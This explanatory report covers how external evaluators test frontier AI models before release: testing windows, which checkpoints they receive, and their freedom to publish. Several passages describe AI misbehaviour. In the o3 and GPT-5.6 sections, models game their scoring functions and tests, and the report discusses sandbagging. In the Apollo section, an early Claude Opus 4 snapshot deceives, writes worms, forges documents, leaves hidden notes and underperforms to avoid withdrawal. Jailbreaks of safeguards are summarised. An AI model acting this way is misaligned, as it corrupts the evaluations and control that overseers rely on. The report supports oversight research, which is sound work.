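# Access limits reported by external pre-deployment evaluators of frontier AI models

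## What external evaluators do before a model is released

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Before releasing one, some developers let an outside organisation test it or check the company's own evidence about it. These external evaluators look mostly for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or doing AI research without human help, and for weaknesses in the model's safeguards. Few laws require developers to admit evaluators, so the developer usually decides who gets access, for how long and with what tools. When an evaluator finds nothing alarming, the model may be harmless, or the evaluator may have had too little time or access to find the harm. Readers need to know the terms of access to judge which is more likely.

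### From training to release

Developers train a model in stages. The model first learns from a very large body of data. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI lists public internet material, data from partner organisations, and material from users and human trainers. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and tests them. The public learns about these tests mostly from the system card, a document the developer publishes with the model that describes its capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes repeated testing of this sort as part of its process for deciding on a release.

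One of the last checkpoints becomes the product, usually with extra software around it that blocks some requests. A single model can also become two products, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable, for general use, has safeguards that stop it from doing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos, for vetted customers, has looser ones.

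External evaluators usually test a nearly finished checkpoint shortly before launch. They can only report what the model actually did, so much of their work is elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability through good prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Poor elicitation produces a low score that looks the same as a safe model's score.

### How the practice began

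External evaluation of frontier models before release dates from GPT-4. In 2022 OpenAI gave early versions of that model to outside experts. The experts included ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The team also tested Anthropic's Claude and published on both models in March 2023, the month GPT-4 was released. It became an independent nonprofit called METR in December 2023, so older documents call it ARC Evals.

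METR later clarified that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either model. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations, all under non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would affect the decision to release. The team also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

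In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, told the White House that they would put their models through internal and external testing before release. In May 2024, around the time of a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to take outside evaluations into account where appropriate. Both commitments were voluntary, and the United States still relies on self-regulation. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six companies signed a new White House accord on 29 September 2026. Duball describes the accord as a four-point plan that centres on independent audits and internal controls (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

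### The evaluators

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies AI agents, which are models that carry out long computer tasks on their own, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Donations pay for most of its work. METR names foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute among its donors, and it also has a small contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has not accepted payment from frontier AI companies for running evaluations. It does accept what it calls a significant amount of free tokens, the units of text by which companies meter the use of their models.

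A company that dislikes METR's conclusions has little influence over METR's budget, but it can refuse early access next time. METR's record suggests that this would matter. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, twelve of which came out of partnerships with developers. The other three, all on the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, had no company involvement, and METR does that kind of work only after a model is released.

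Apollo Research has a narrower focus, which its *18-month update* (2024) describes as "deceptively aligned" AI, meaning systems that appear to share their developers' aims but do not. It calls the resulting behaviour scheming. The organisation started in mid-2023 with some initial funding and an estimated $1.4 million gap in its first-year budget, and said it intended to act as an external auditor. In 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1 before release and published a paper with fuller results than the system card had room for. It says it ran evaluations for all the major developers in 2025.

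The British government set up its evaluator in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, ministers argued that developers' own safety research had no common standard, and that only governments can run national security tests because these need very sensitive knowledge. The Institute reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and pre-deployment access to leading models. A minister told the UK Parliament that the Institute would test open and closed models, wherever they come from. Its access to unreleased models still depends on companies agreeing to provide it. The UK government announced a partnership with Anthropic on responsible development and deployment, but Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relays a *Financial Times*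 story that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving the Institute access beforehand.

The American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. It is called the US AI Safety Institute in documents from 2024, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in documents from 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). *AP sources* also reports that its staff now answer informally to a White House office, which has raised worries about its independence. The British and American institutes both tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, notes that they used some of METR's tasks. The four organisations are therefore not entirely separate, since two have used a third's tests and one helps to fund another.

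In August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the US government had also drawn up a voluntary framework for testing how well American models can hack. The White House had still not published it a month later, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

### Capabilities, safeguards and the developer's own evidence

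"External evaluation" covers three different jobs. The most familiar is testing for dangerous capabilities, where the evaluator gives the model tasks and sees how far it gets. METR's usual measure is the time horizon. METR uses tasks that would take a skilled person varying amounts of time, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same set-up, for instance by exploiting bugs to uncover a task's hidden tests. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) when it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) when it excluded the affected attempts. It regarded none of these as a robust measurement. Instead, it used the long-term trend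 in AI capabilities and benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

Evaluators also test safeguards, taking the model's abilities as given and attacking the protections around it. These include the filters meant to stop users from getting help with a weapon and the systems a company uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR has recently concentrated on the monitoring systems. In March 2026 it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's, and in October it described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee worked with one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. New vulnerabilities were found in both exercises. Such monitoring matters well before launch because a company's staff may already be using the model internally. In January 2025 METR argued that models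 can be dangerous before deployment and that pre-deployment testing is not an adequate framework for managing the risk.

The evaluator's remaining job is to review the developer's tests and reasoning, and it may do this without running any tests of its own. In March, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, working from an unredacted copy. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers another Anthropic report, which relied heavily on evidence the public cannot see: internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of faster research, and a survey about how the company uses its models. Among other things, METR assessed whether the information adequately supported each major claim. It did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the published report.

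According to Barnes, this work is growing because the companies' arguments for the safety of their models are becoming more complex and depend on details of how the companies trained the models and built the protections. A tester who only sends prompts to the finished product will not see most of those details. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment and access to internal tools, but kept the right to require some redactions.

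### Access statements

An access statement is a sentence or passage in which an evaluator or a developer says what access an external evaluation had. Some are very short. In its summary on Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) described its capability testing as "conducted via API access granted over a period of 10 business days". (An API, or application programming interface, lets the tester's software send prompts to the model and receive its answers.) This description gives the duration and means of access but leaves much else unspecified.

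A full statement would cover five things. METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol comes close:

| Item | What the reader learns | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long the evaluator had working access before its findings were due | No figure |
| Version | Which checkpoint the evaluator tested, and with which safeguards | The final checkpoint and a "railfree" version |
| Technical access | What the evaluator could see and do | API access, including the raw reasoning trace |
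| Background information | What the developer told the evaluator | A set-up guide for OpenAI's Codex coding software, and answers to a questionnaire about risk |
| Freedom to publish | Who could change or block the findings | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post |

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Developers often hide it from ordinary users or show them only a summary. METR does not explain "railfree", but it presumably means a version of the model without some or all of the usual refusals.

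METR reported how many days of access it had for Opus 5.5 in September, but not for GPT-5.6 Sol in June. If one evaluator's reporting varies between releases, comparing access across evaluators and developers will be even harder. An omission may mean that access was poor, that an NDA covered the detail, or that nobody thought to write it down.

### What a mention in a system card means

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) tells customers that external evaluators, including METR and a firm called Frontier Design, tested the model before release. The executive summary of the model's *System Card* (2026) concludes that Opus 5.5 is still far from substituting for Anthropic's researchers, and that the company's internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. It adds that the findings from external testing were consistent with this.

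METR's description of the same work is more guarded. It asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. These questions are close to Anthropic's own, but METR stated that it had not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. It also stated that its summary was not an assessment of whether the model had particular alignment properties, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Both descriptions can be right, but a reader who stopped at the executive summary could easily think METR had jointly signed off on the risk decision.

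Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from misalignment to be low, based on its August 2026 Risk Report. METR did not publish its review of the report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings until 20 October, four weeks after Opus 5.5 went on sale.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR went further and said it did not believe the model met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR explained in a footnote that, by informal understanding, OpenAI's reviewers were checking for confidential material, and that it changed no conclusion at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR wrote that nobody should read the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". METR had far better access in 2026 than it had to GPT-4, but it still declined to call itself an auditor. It also called the arrangement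 an excellent step forward, because evaluators and developers could try out methods without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

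## How long evaluators had, and what the time allowed

The testing window runs from the day an evaluator can first run its tests on a model to the day the developer needs the findings. If a login arrives on Monday but fails until Wednesday, the window opens on Wednesday. The deadline for findings usually falls some days before release.

The reported length of an evaluator's access depends on which dates are counted, as METR's work on OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024 shows. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the dates from METR's own report. METR got the model on 3 September and evaluated it until 9 September, and OpenAI released it on 12 September. An access statement could accurately report that access began nine days before release, that the evaluation window was six days long, or that the window included at most five working days because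 of a weekend.

The date of an evaluator's report is an even poorer guide to how long the evaluator had. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists 7 August 2024 as the publication date of its GPT-4o findings, almost three months after OpenAI launched the model.

### The windows on record

The table lists evaluation lengths stated by evaluators or developers. Most come from miclchen, who used Claude Opus 4.6 to find them, then spot-checked and corrected the results, so they deserve some caution. SecureBio tests models for biological risks.

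| Model and release | Evaluator | Length reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days | METR, via miclchen |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | METR, via miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | OpenAI, via miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | METR, via miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Three weeks (METR) or 15 days (OpenAI) | METR and OpenAI, via miclchen |
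| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | METR, via miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access 7 days before launch | Anthropic, via miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR, via miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | Anthropic, via miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | Anthropic, via miclchen |
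| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Anthropic, via miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Anthropic, via miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | OpenAI, via miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | None given | METR |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | METR |

Some of these lengths are in calendar time and others in business days. The UK institute's eight days with Opus 4.5 began on a Thursday and included a weekend, so about six were working days. METR's ten business days with Opus 5.5 covered two calendar weeks. Some entries give how long the work took, and others how long the evaluator had access. For example, METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release but evaluated it over three. METR got its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November and gave OpenAI preliminary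 findings on 14 November, so by the strict definition the window was closer to ten days than to two weeks.

METR had less than a week with o1-preview, three weeks with o3 and GPT-5, and two with Opus 5.5, so its windows have not steadily shrunk. The UK institute's record with Anthropic looks worse. It had eight days with Opus 4.5, three working days with Opus 4.6 and then, by Kelly's account, no early access to Mythos 5.1. But miclchen left out every evaluation with no published length, and warns that the rest may not represent the industry. Developers could be more willing to publish the length when it reflects well on them.

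Google has only one entry in miclchen's collection, Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024. External groups tested the model for "a number of weeks", which could mean two weeks or ten.

A single figure for testing time can't describe the external testing of OpenAI's newest models, because each set of tests needs its own dates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate entries for the UK institute's alignment tests, Apollo Research's alignment tests, and the UK institute's tests of monitorability, which is how well a monitor can catch the model misbehaving.

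The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks. None of the windows for which the table gives a number is that long. Such a window would take up a good part of the current release cycle. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) 75 days later, on 17 November. Twenty business days are four calendar weeks, more than a third of that gap.

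### What METR learned from o1-preview

METR ran o1-preview and o1-mini on its tasks for autonomy and AI research. Neither model did better than the best public model METR had already tested, but METR said it could not confidently put an upper bound on what the models could do.

METR had several reasons to doubt that its scores showed the models' full capabilities. The models' reasoning and planning looked strong, and many of their remaining failures looked fixable. Small changes to the agent scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps) had already raised scores substantially. Scores were still rising when METR had to stop, and it had only begun to adapt the scaffold to the models.

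### METR's evaluation of o3 and o4-mini

METR had longer with o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models that OpenAI released in April 2025. It tested earlier checkpoints of both. METR said the work lasted "only three weeks", while OpenAI reported 15 days in the models' system card. Both figures probably describe the same period, since three working weeks contain 15 working days. OpenAI also shared some of its internal test results and gave METR context for interpreting results.

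METR used its time-horizon method. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists three sets of tasks the method uses: HCAST, a broad collection of software problems; RE-Bench, a smaller set of machine-learning research problems; and SWAA, a set of short computer tasks. METR usually runs a model about eight times on each task.

OpenAI's summary gives a time horizon of about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini. Both models did better than other public models of the time and better than METR had projected from earlier trends. METR did not think the results showed that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks.

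METR found that o3 cheated, which METR calls reward hacking, in roughly 1% of all attempts, though the rate varied widely by task. One RE-Bench task asks the model to make a piece of code run faster on a graphics processor. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring, for instance by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short time. METR scored successful cheats as zero.

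METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports cheating in 0.7% of o3's HCAST runs and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of around 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggested that cheating may be more common on RE-Bench because the model can see the whole scoring function, though the tasks are also harder and the scaffold differed.

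In one transcript, o3 had to write fast code whose output the scorer would compare with a known correct answer. The model searched the running program for the answer the scorer had already worked out, and returned that instead of doing the calculation. It also stopped the scorer from measuring the true running time. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" each time. Telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it.

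METR published this material in a post on 5 June, seven weeks after the models came out. The post drew partly on the released version of o3, which METR could study without a pre-release deadline. OpenAI could use such findings for later models, but they came too late to inform the decision to release o3.

METR reported that it had tried only simple agent scaffolds in the three weeks. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying it expected higher performance with more elicitation effort. METR also could not rule out sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance. It saw no sign of this in o3's outputs, but sandbagging would not necessarily show there. Extra weeks would have helped much more with the scaffolds than with the sandbagging, since METR thought reliable detection would probably require analyzing the model's internal reasoning.

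### The *Financial Times* report

A few days before o3's release, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply cut its safety testing. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) says testing went from months to days. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3. People involved said the work was less thorough and lacked resources, and sources attributed the rush to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. Windows Central adds that the shorter schedule applied to both OpenAI's safety staff and outside groups.

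When asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing and managing dangerous capabilities. The first models OpenAI released under the new version were o3 and o4-mini.

METR had three weeks, which is longer than "just days", but both accounts may be right. Different groups got access at different times, and the newspaper's sources may have been describing other tests or a later checkpoint. The six months for GPT-4 are also hard to compare with any single evaluator's window. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for that model about seven months before launch, but miclchen found no statement of how long any of them had access. The newspaper's report is decent evidence that people inside the process felt rushed, but weaker evidence that every evaluator's window shrank, and METR's grew between o1-preview and o3.

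### A time budget

Suppose an evaluator has 100 tasks ready and makes 6 two-hour attempts at each. The 600 attempts take 1,200 hours in total. With 20 running in parallel, they finish in 60 hours, or two and a half days around the clock.

Someone then has to read the transcripts (the records of what the model wrote and did) to find out what happened. If each takes 15 minutes, all 600 take 150 person-hours. That is almost four 40-hour weeks for one person, or just under five eight-hour days for a team of four.

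METR's actual workload seems to be about this size. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 tasks, which take humans from a few minutes to a whole day each, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. With the eight attempts per task that Epoch AI reports, the example would take 80 hours of running and 200 person-hours of reading.

The UK institute had three working days to test Opus 4.6. In that time, a team of four would have 96 person-hours. It could run the original 600 attempts once and read about two-thirds of the transcripts, provided that nothing broke and the team did no other work. In ten working days, the same team would have 320 person-hours. It could run and read everything twice, with 20 hours left to decide what to change between rounds, so it would have a chance to fix its mistakes.

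With more computers, an evaluator can finish a set of attempts sooner, but can't read the transcripts any faster or shorten a single attempt. If a model works on one task for two days, the evaluator waits two days. This matters more as models take on longer tasks. If each attempt in the example took 20 hours, the running time would rise from 60 hours to 600, or 25 days. Running 200 attempts in parallel would bring it back to 60 hours, if the developer allowed that much use, but the evaluator would have far longer transcripts to read.

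### Why short windows make models look weaker

When a model completes a task without cheating, the evaluator knows it can do the task, but a failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, a tool may have broken, the instructions may have been confusing, or the scaffold may have cut the model off too early. To find out which, the evaluator reads the transcript, changes the set-up and runs the task again.

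Evaluators try different set-ups and keep the best one, so the score tends to rise as they try more. If the deadline comes before they finish, the reported score is lower than the model could have reached. METR suspected this had happened with o1-preview, and for the same reason expected o3 to do better with more effort from evaluators.

With fewer attempts, the average success rate is noisier but not lower, and evaluators are less likely to see a rare success. If a model succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts, six attempts will include at least one success only about 26% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶), while sixty will include one about 95% of the time. If the task is breaking into a particular system, an attacker may need to succeed only once, so six failures are weak evidence of safety.

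Too little time can also inflate a score, because evaluators who can't read the transcripts may count a model's cheating as success. Counting it that way would have raised METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol more than twentyfold. Rushed elicitation makes a model look weaker, and a reader who sees only the final score cannot tell how far the two errors cancel out.

Limited testing time matters less when a model is far below the danger level, because a rough test is then enough. If METR had underestimated o3's 90-minute time horizon by a factor of four, the true figure would still have been only six hours. The same error could reverse the conclusion for a model close to the danger level.

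### Whether automation makes short windows enough

A developer could argue that evaluators no longer need long windows, because they arrive with prepared tasks and software to run and grade them. This argument has considerable merit. METR could hardly have tested o1-preview in six days without a prepared suite. A model can also do some of the reading, which takes more of the evaluators' time than anything else.

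METR looked for cheating by o3 by using Claude 3.7 Sonnet to monitor transcripts on HCAST and by searching for suspiciously high scores on RE-Bench. Both methods raised so many false alarms that METR used them only to pick out runs for people to check. METR then compared the methods on RE-Bench runs by an older Claude model. Together they found five real cases of cheating. Both methods caught two of these, the monitoring model alone caught two, and the score search alone caught one. METR concluded that it might be seriously undercounting cheating.

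The monitor was crude, as METR admitted, and had received little tuning. Today's models would probably do better. METR staff also read every run in three groups of RE-Bench tasks and found many more attempts to cheat. The score search could not have found many of these, because they had failed and so had not produced a high score. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model tries to cheat needs to find the failed attempts as well.

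In a more encouraging pilot, METR wrote an automatic classifier that looked for signs of cheating in o3's reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries. OpenAI then sent back the 15 cases with the highest scores and 10 picked at random from the rest. METR's reviewers confirmed that the classifier had correctly identified reasoning about cheating. The classifier saved them a lot of reading, but ten random cases are too few to give a good estimate of how many rarer cases it missed.

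Prepared tasks have a more basic weakness because evaluators build them before they know what the new model will do. METR had tried out its tasks on people and AI agents to make them hard to cheat on, but o3 still found ways to cheat. By GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's highest estimate was also well beyond the task lengths its suite could measure reliably. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

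Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that that update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. So evaluators can automate much of the work of running tests and some of the work of reading results, but they still need people to invent good tests. They may not discover they need a new test until they have the model.

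Automated evaluation is most convincing when the new model resembles the last one and the old tasks are still hard for it. A few days may then be enough to confirm that little has changed. When a model does something unexpected, which external evaluators most need to catch, most of the useful work starts after the automated run ends.

Developers can give evaluators more time without delaying a release by handing over the model before it is finished. OpenAI says it has given outside testers secure access to early checkpoints, along with some of its own results. METR spent its seven days with GPT-4.5 on an earlier checkpoint, which it received a week before release. However, the developer may keep changing the model after the evaluator has tested it.

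## Whether the version tested is the version released

A released model can differ from the one evaluators tested even without further training. Users get the trained model together with safety filters, a system prompt (instructions that the developer or a business customer places before each conversation), tools and a limit on how much the model may reason before it answers. The developer can change any of these between the test and the release.

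### Which differences raise a score and which lower it

More training usually makes a model more capable, but not equally in every area. Anthropic tested several snapshots, or checkpoints, of Claude Opus 4 and found that some did better on weapons-related tests and others on hacking or autonomous work. As a precaution, it included every snapshot's scores in the report for the people deciding on the release. An outside evaluator with only one snapshot could easily have received one that was weak in the evaluator's own field.

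Training a model to refuse lowers its measured ability, because a refusal normally counts as a failure. In two of SecureBio's biology tests, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions, but did better on the ones they answered than the newer checkpoint SecureBio was examining. Scoring only the answered questions helps correct for refusals, though those questions may also be easier. Filters outside the model have a similar effect. When Anthropic reran biology prompts on Opus 4 with its new safeguards on, the safeguards blocked every harmful response.

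Tools and reasoning time raise scores. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses extra computing power to work on a problem in parallel. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the Pro setting scored 81.67% on a test of the unwritten know-how needed to make a biological weapon, above the expert baseline of 80%. Ordinary GPT-5.5 scored below that baseline. The UK institute allowed GPT-5.5 up to 50 million tokens per attempt on short hacking tasks and 100 million on simulated networks, and the model's performance was still improving at those limits.

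A system prompt can make a behaviour more or less likely to appear in testing. One that tells a model to pursue a goal at any cost may bring out behaviour that an ordinary customer's instructions would not, and this became a point of dispute when Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.

### Apollo Research and the early Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic contracted Apollo to test an early snapshot for sabotage and deception, to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment. The snapshot engaged in more strategic deception than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. It also schemed more proactively than past models and sometimes doubled down when Apollo asked follow-up questions. Apollo found instances of it trying to write self-propagating worms, fabricating legal documents and leaving hidden notes for future instances of itself. It could also deliberately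 underperform when it discovered that a high score would lead to its withdrawal.

Apollo didn't think the worms and forgeries would have worked, or that the snapshot could cause a catastrophe while scheming. The snapshot was also worse than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI models. But it schemed so often when deception was useful that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it internally or externally.

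Anthropic had seen much the same behaviour in its own tests. It attributed most, but not all, of this to early snapshots being far too willing to follow harmful system prompts, a fault it had not yet fixed. Some would plan terrorist attacks when prompted. After several rounds of changes to the training, including restoring a relevant dataset it had accidentally left out, Anthropic judged the problem largely solved. It also pointed out that Apollo told the model in most of its tests to pursue a goal "at any cost", and that invented names such as "SocialMedia Co." made the absolute risk hard to judge. Even so, it called the increase over Claude 3.7 Sonnet highly concerning.

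Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It ran similar scenarios with its own automated auditing tool, among other checks, and concluded that the final model behaved roughly like other deployed models.

Anthropic's explanation is believable, since a model that obeys harmful system prompts would do badly in tests built on such prompts. But Anthropic says it does not cover everything, and rerunning Apollo's scenarios would have been the most direct way to measure what was left. Another late fix in the same training run targeted Opus 4's tendency to carry on once it believed it had begun escaping from Anthropic's servers. Anthropic added this training very late, and the behaviour was still largely present in the final model.

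Apollo's warning applied to a snapshot that Anthropic did not release, so it is not a verdict on the released model. Apollo's work is also not evidence that the released model was safe.

### METR and GPT-4.5

METR had access to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for a week. In that time, METR ran quick experiments with its own autonomy and AI research tasks, using an agent scaffold optimised for a different model, o1. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reports a time horizon of around 30 minutes. The checkpoint's performance was between GPT-4o's and o1's, in line with the benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. METR thought checking a developer's internal results this way was a promising direction for outside evaluators.

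The card's account of METR's work ends with a warning that third parties can give only limited assurances based on capability tests of a fully trained model. Stronger assurances might require testing the model during development, testing it for sandbagging and allowing for known gaps in elicitation. METR had little chance to do any of these with a borrowed scaffold and a single checkpoint.

OpenAI ran automated tests for dangerous capabilities throughout training and on early checkpoints, then made a final sweep on the launched model. This let it see how scores changed between versions, whereas METR saw only one version and some of OpenAI's numbers. OpenAI also cautioned that exact performance in production might vary slightly with the final parameters, the system prompt and system updates. A slight change would hardly matter for a model this far from fully automating AI research.

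### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. The institutes first ran their tests on a development set of tasks, fixed the problems they found in prompts and environments, and then ran the full set (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

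In a disclaimer in the technical report, the institutes wrote that they had assessed a pre-deployment version and that an updated version might yield different findings. On the next page, however, they identified the model as the released one, using its dated API name, "claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022". They gave its release date there as 10 October, but as 22 October in the introduction. The tested checkpoint may have been identical to the release, with the disclaimer added out of caution, or the institutes may have used the product's name for convenience. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint testing in one sentence but does not identify the checkpoint. In their later report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote that they had tested "a version of" that model.

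Some results were close enough that a small difference between versions could matter. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that, in the American tests, the new model solved 13 of 40 public hacking challenges (32.5%) and the best reference model solved 14 (35%). A slightly different checkpoint could have reversed that ranking by solving two more challenges. On the UK institute's "apprentice" level tasks, the new model led by 36% to 29%.

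Small differences between versions were less likely to change other findings. Both institutes got past the safeguards in the version they tested using jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The American institute also found that the model scored below human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences without software tools and above them with tools, a far larger difference than a few more days of training would be expected to make. The institutes told readers not to treat any of the results as an indication that the model was safe or appropriate for release.

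### How precisely recent documents identify the version

Descriptions published in 2026 range from stating clearly whether the version tested was the version released to not mentioning it at all. Irregular, listed in the table, is a company that tests models' hacking abilities.

| Model | Evaluator | Version described | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Apollo Research | Two checkpoints, received on 24 and 26 January | Anthropic, via miclchen |
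| GPT-5.5, April | SecureBio | Two pre-release checkpoints that "differ slightly" from the deployed model | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5, April | CAISI and UK AI Security Institute | A "representative launch checkpoint" and one with reduced refusals | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5, April | Apollo Research | A "representative checkpoint of the final model" | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5, April | Irregular | None given | OpenAI |
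| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | METR | The final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | METR |

METR's description is the clearest. The word "representative" could mean that the evaluator had exactly the model OpenAI launched, or one that OpenAI considered similar enough. The SecureBio entry is less reassuring but more useful, because readers can learn from it that the tested and released versions differed. SecureBio planned to rerun its evaluations on the deployed model and report any differences as needed. None of these descriptions includes an identifier that an outsider could use to check whether two versions match.

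Safety filters can change even faster than the model. UK institute researchers took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. According to The Decoder, a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final set-up held. OpenAI said its external red-teaming campaigns, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public had only OpenAI's word for this. The new safeguards may well have worked, but the institute's published result applied to a set-up that OpenAI had already replaced.

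Anthropic has described a better arrangement, in which it gave both government institutes several successive versions of its filters and they looked for weaknesses before and after deployment. Repeated access lets evaluators check whether a fix has worked.

### From the tested checkpoint to the release

To apply an evaluator's result to the released model, a developer needs to argue roughly that the evaluator found the checkpoint to be below a certain level of danger, that the developer knows everything that has changed since then, and that the changes together don't add enough danger for the release to reach that level.

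*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues for stating and defending the assumptions behind an evaluation. These include the assumptions that elicitation was adequate and that a proxy task tests something needed for the dangerous task it stands in for. Developers could also state and defend the assumption that the tested checkpoint is similar to the released version.

Anyone checking whether the tested version is the released one would need to identify both versions exactly and list any changes in training, filters, system prompt, tools and reasoning limits. They would also need scores for both versions on the same tests, run in the same way. The developer holds nearly all of this evidence, but an evaluator can verify part of it by rerunning a sample of its own tests on the release.

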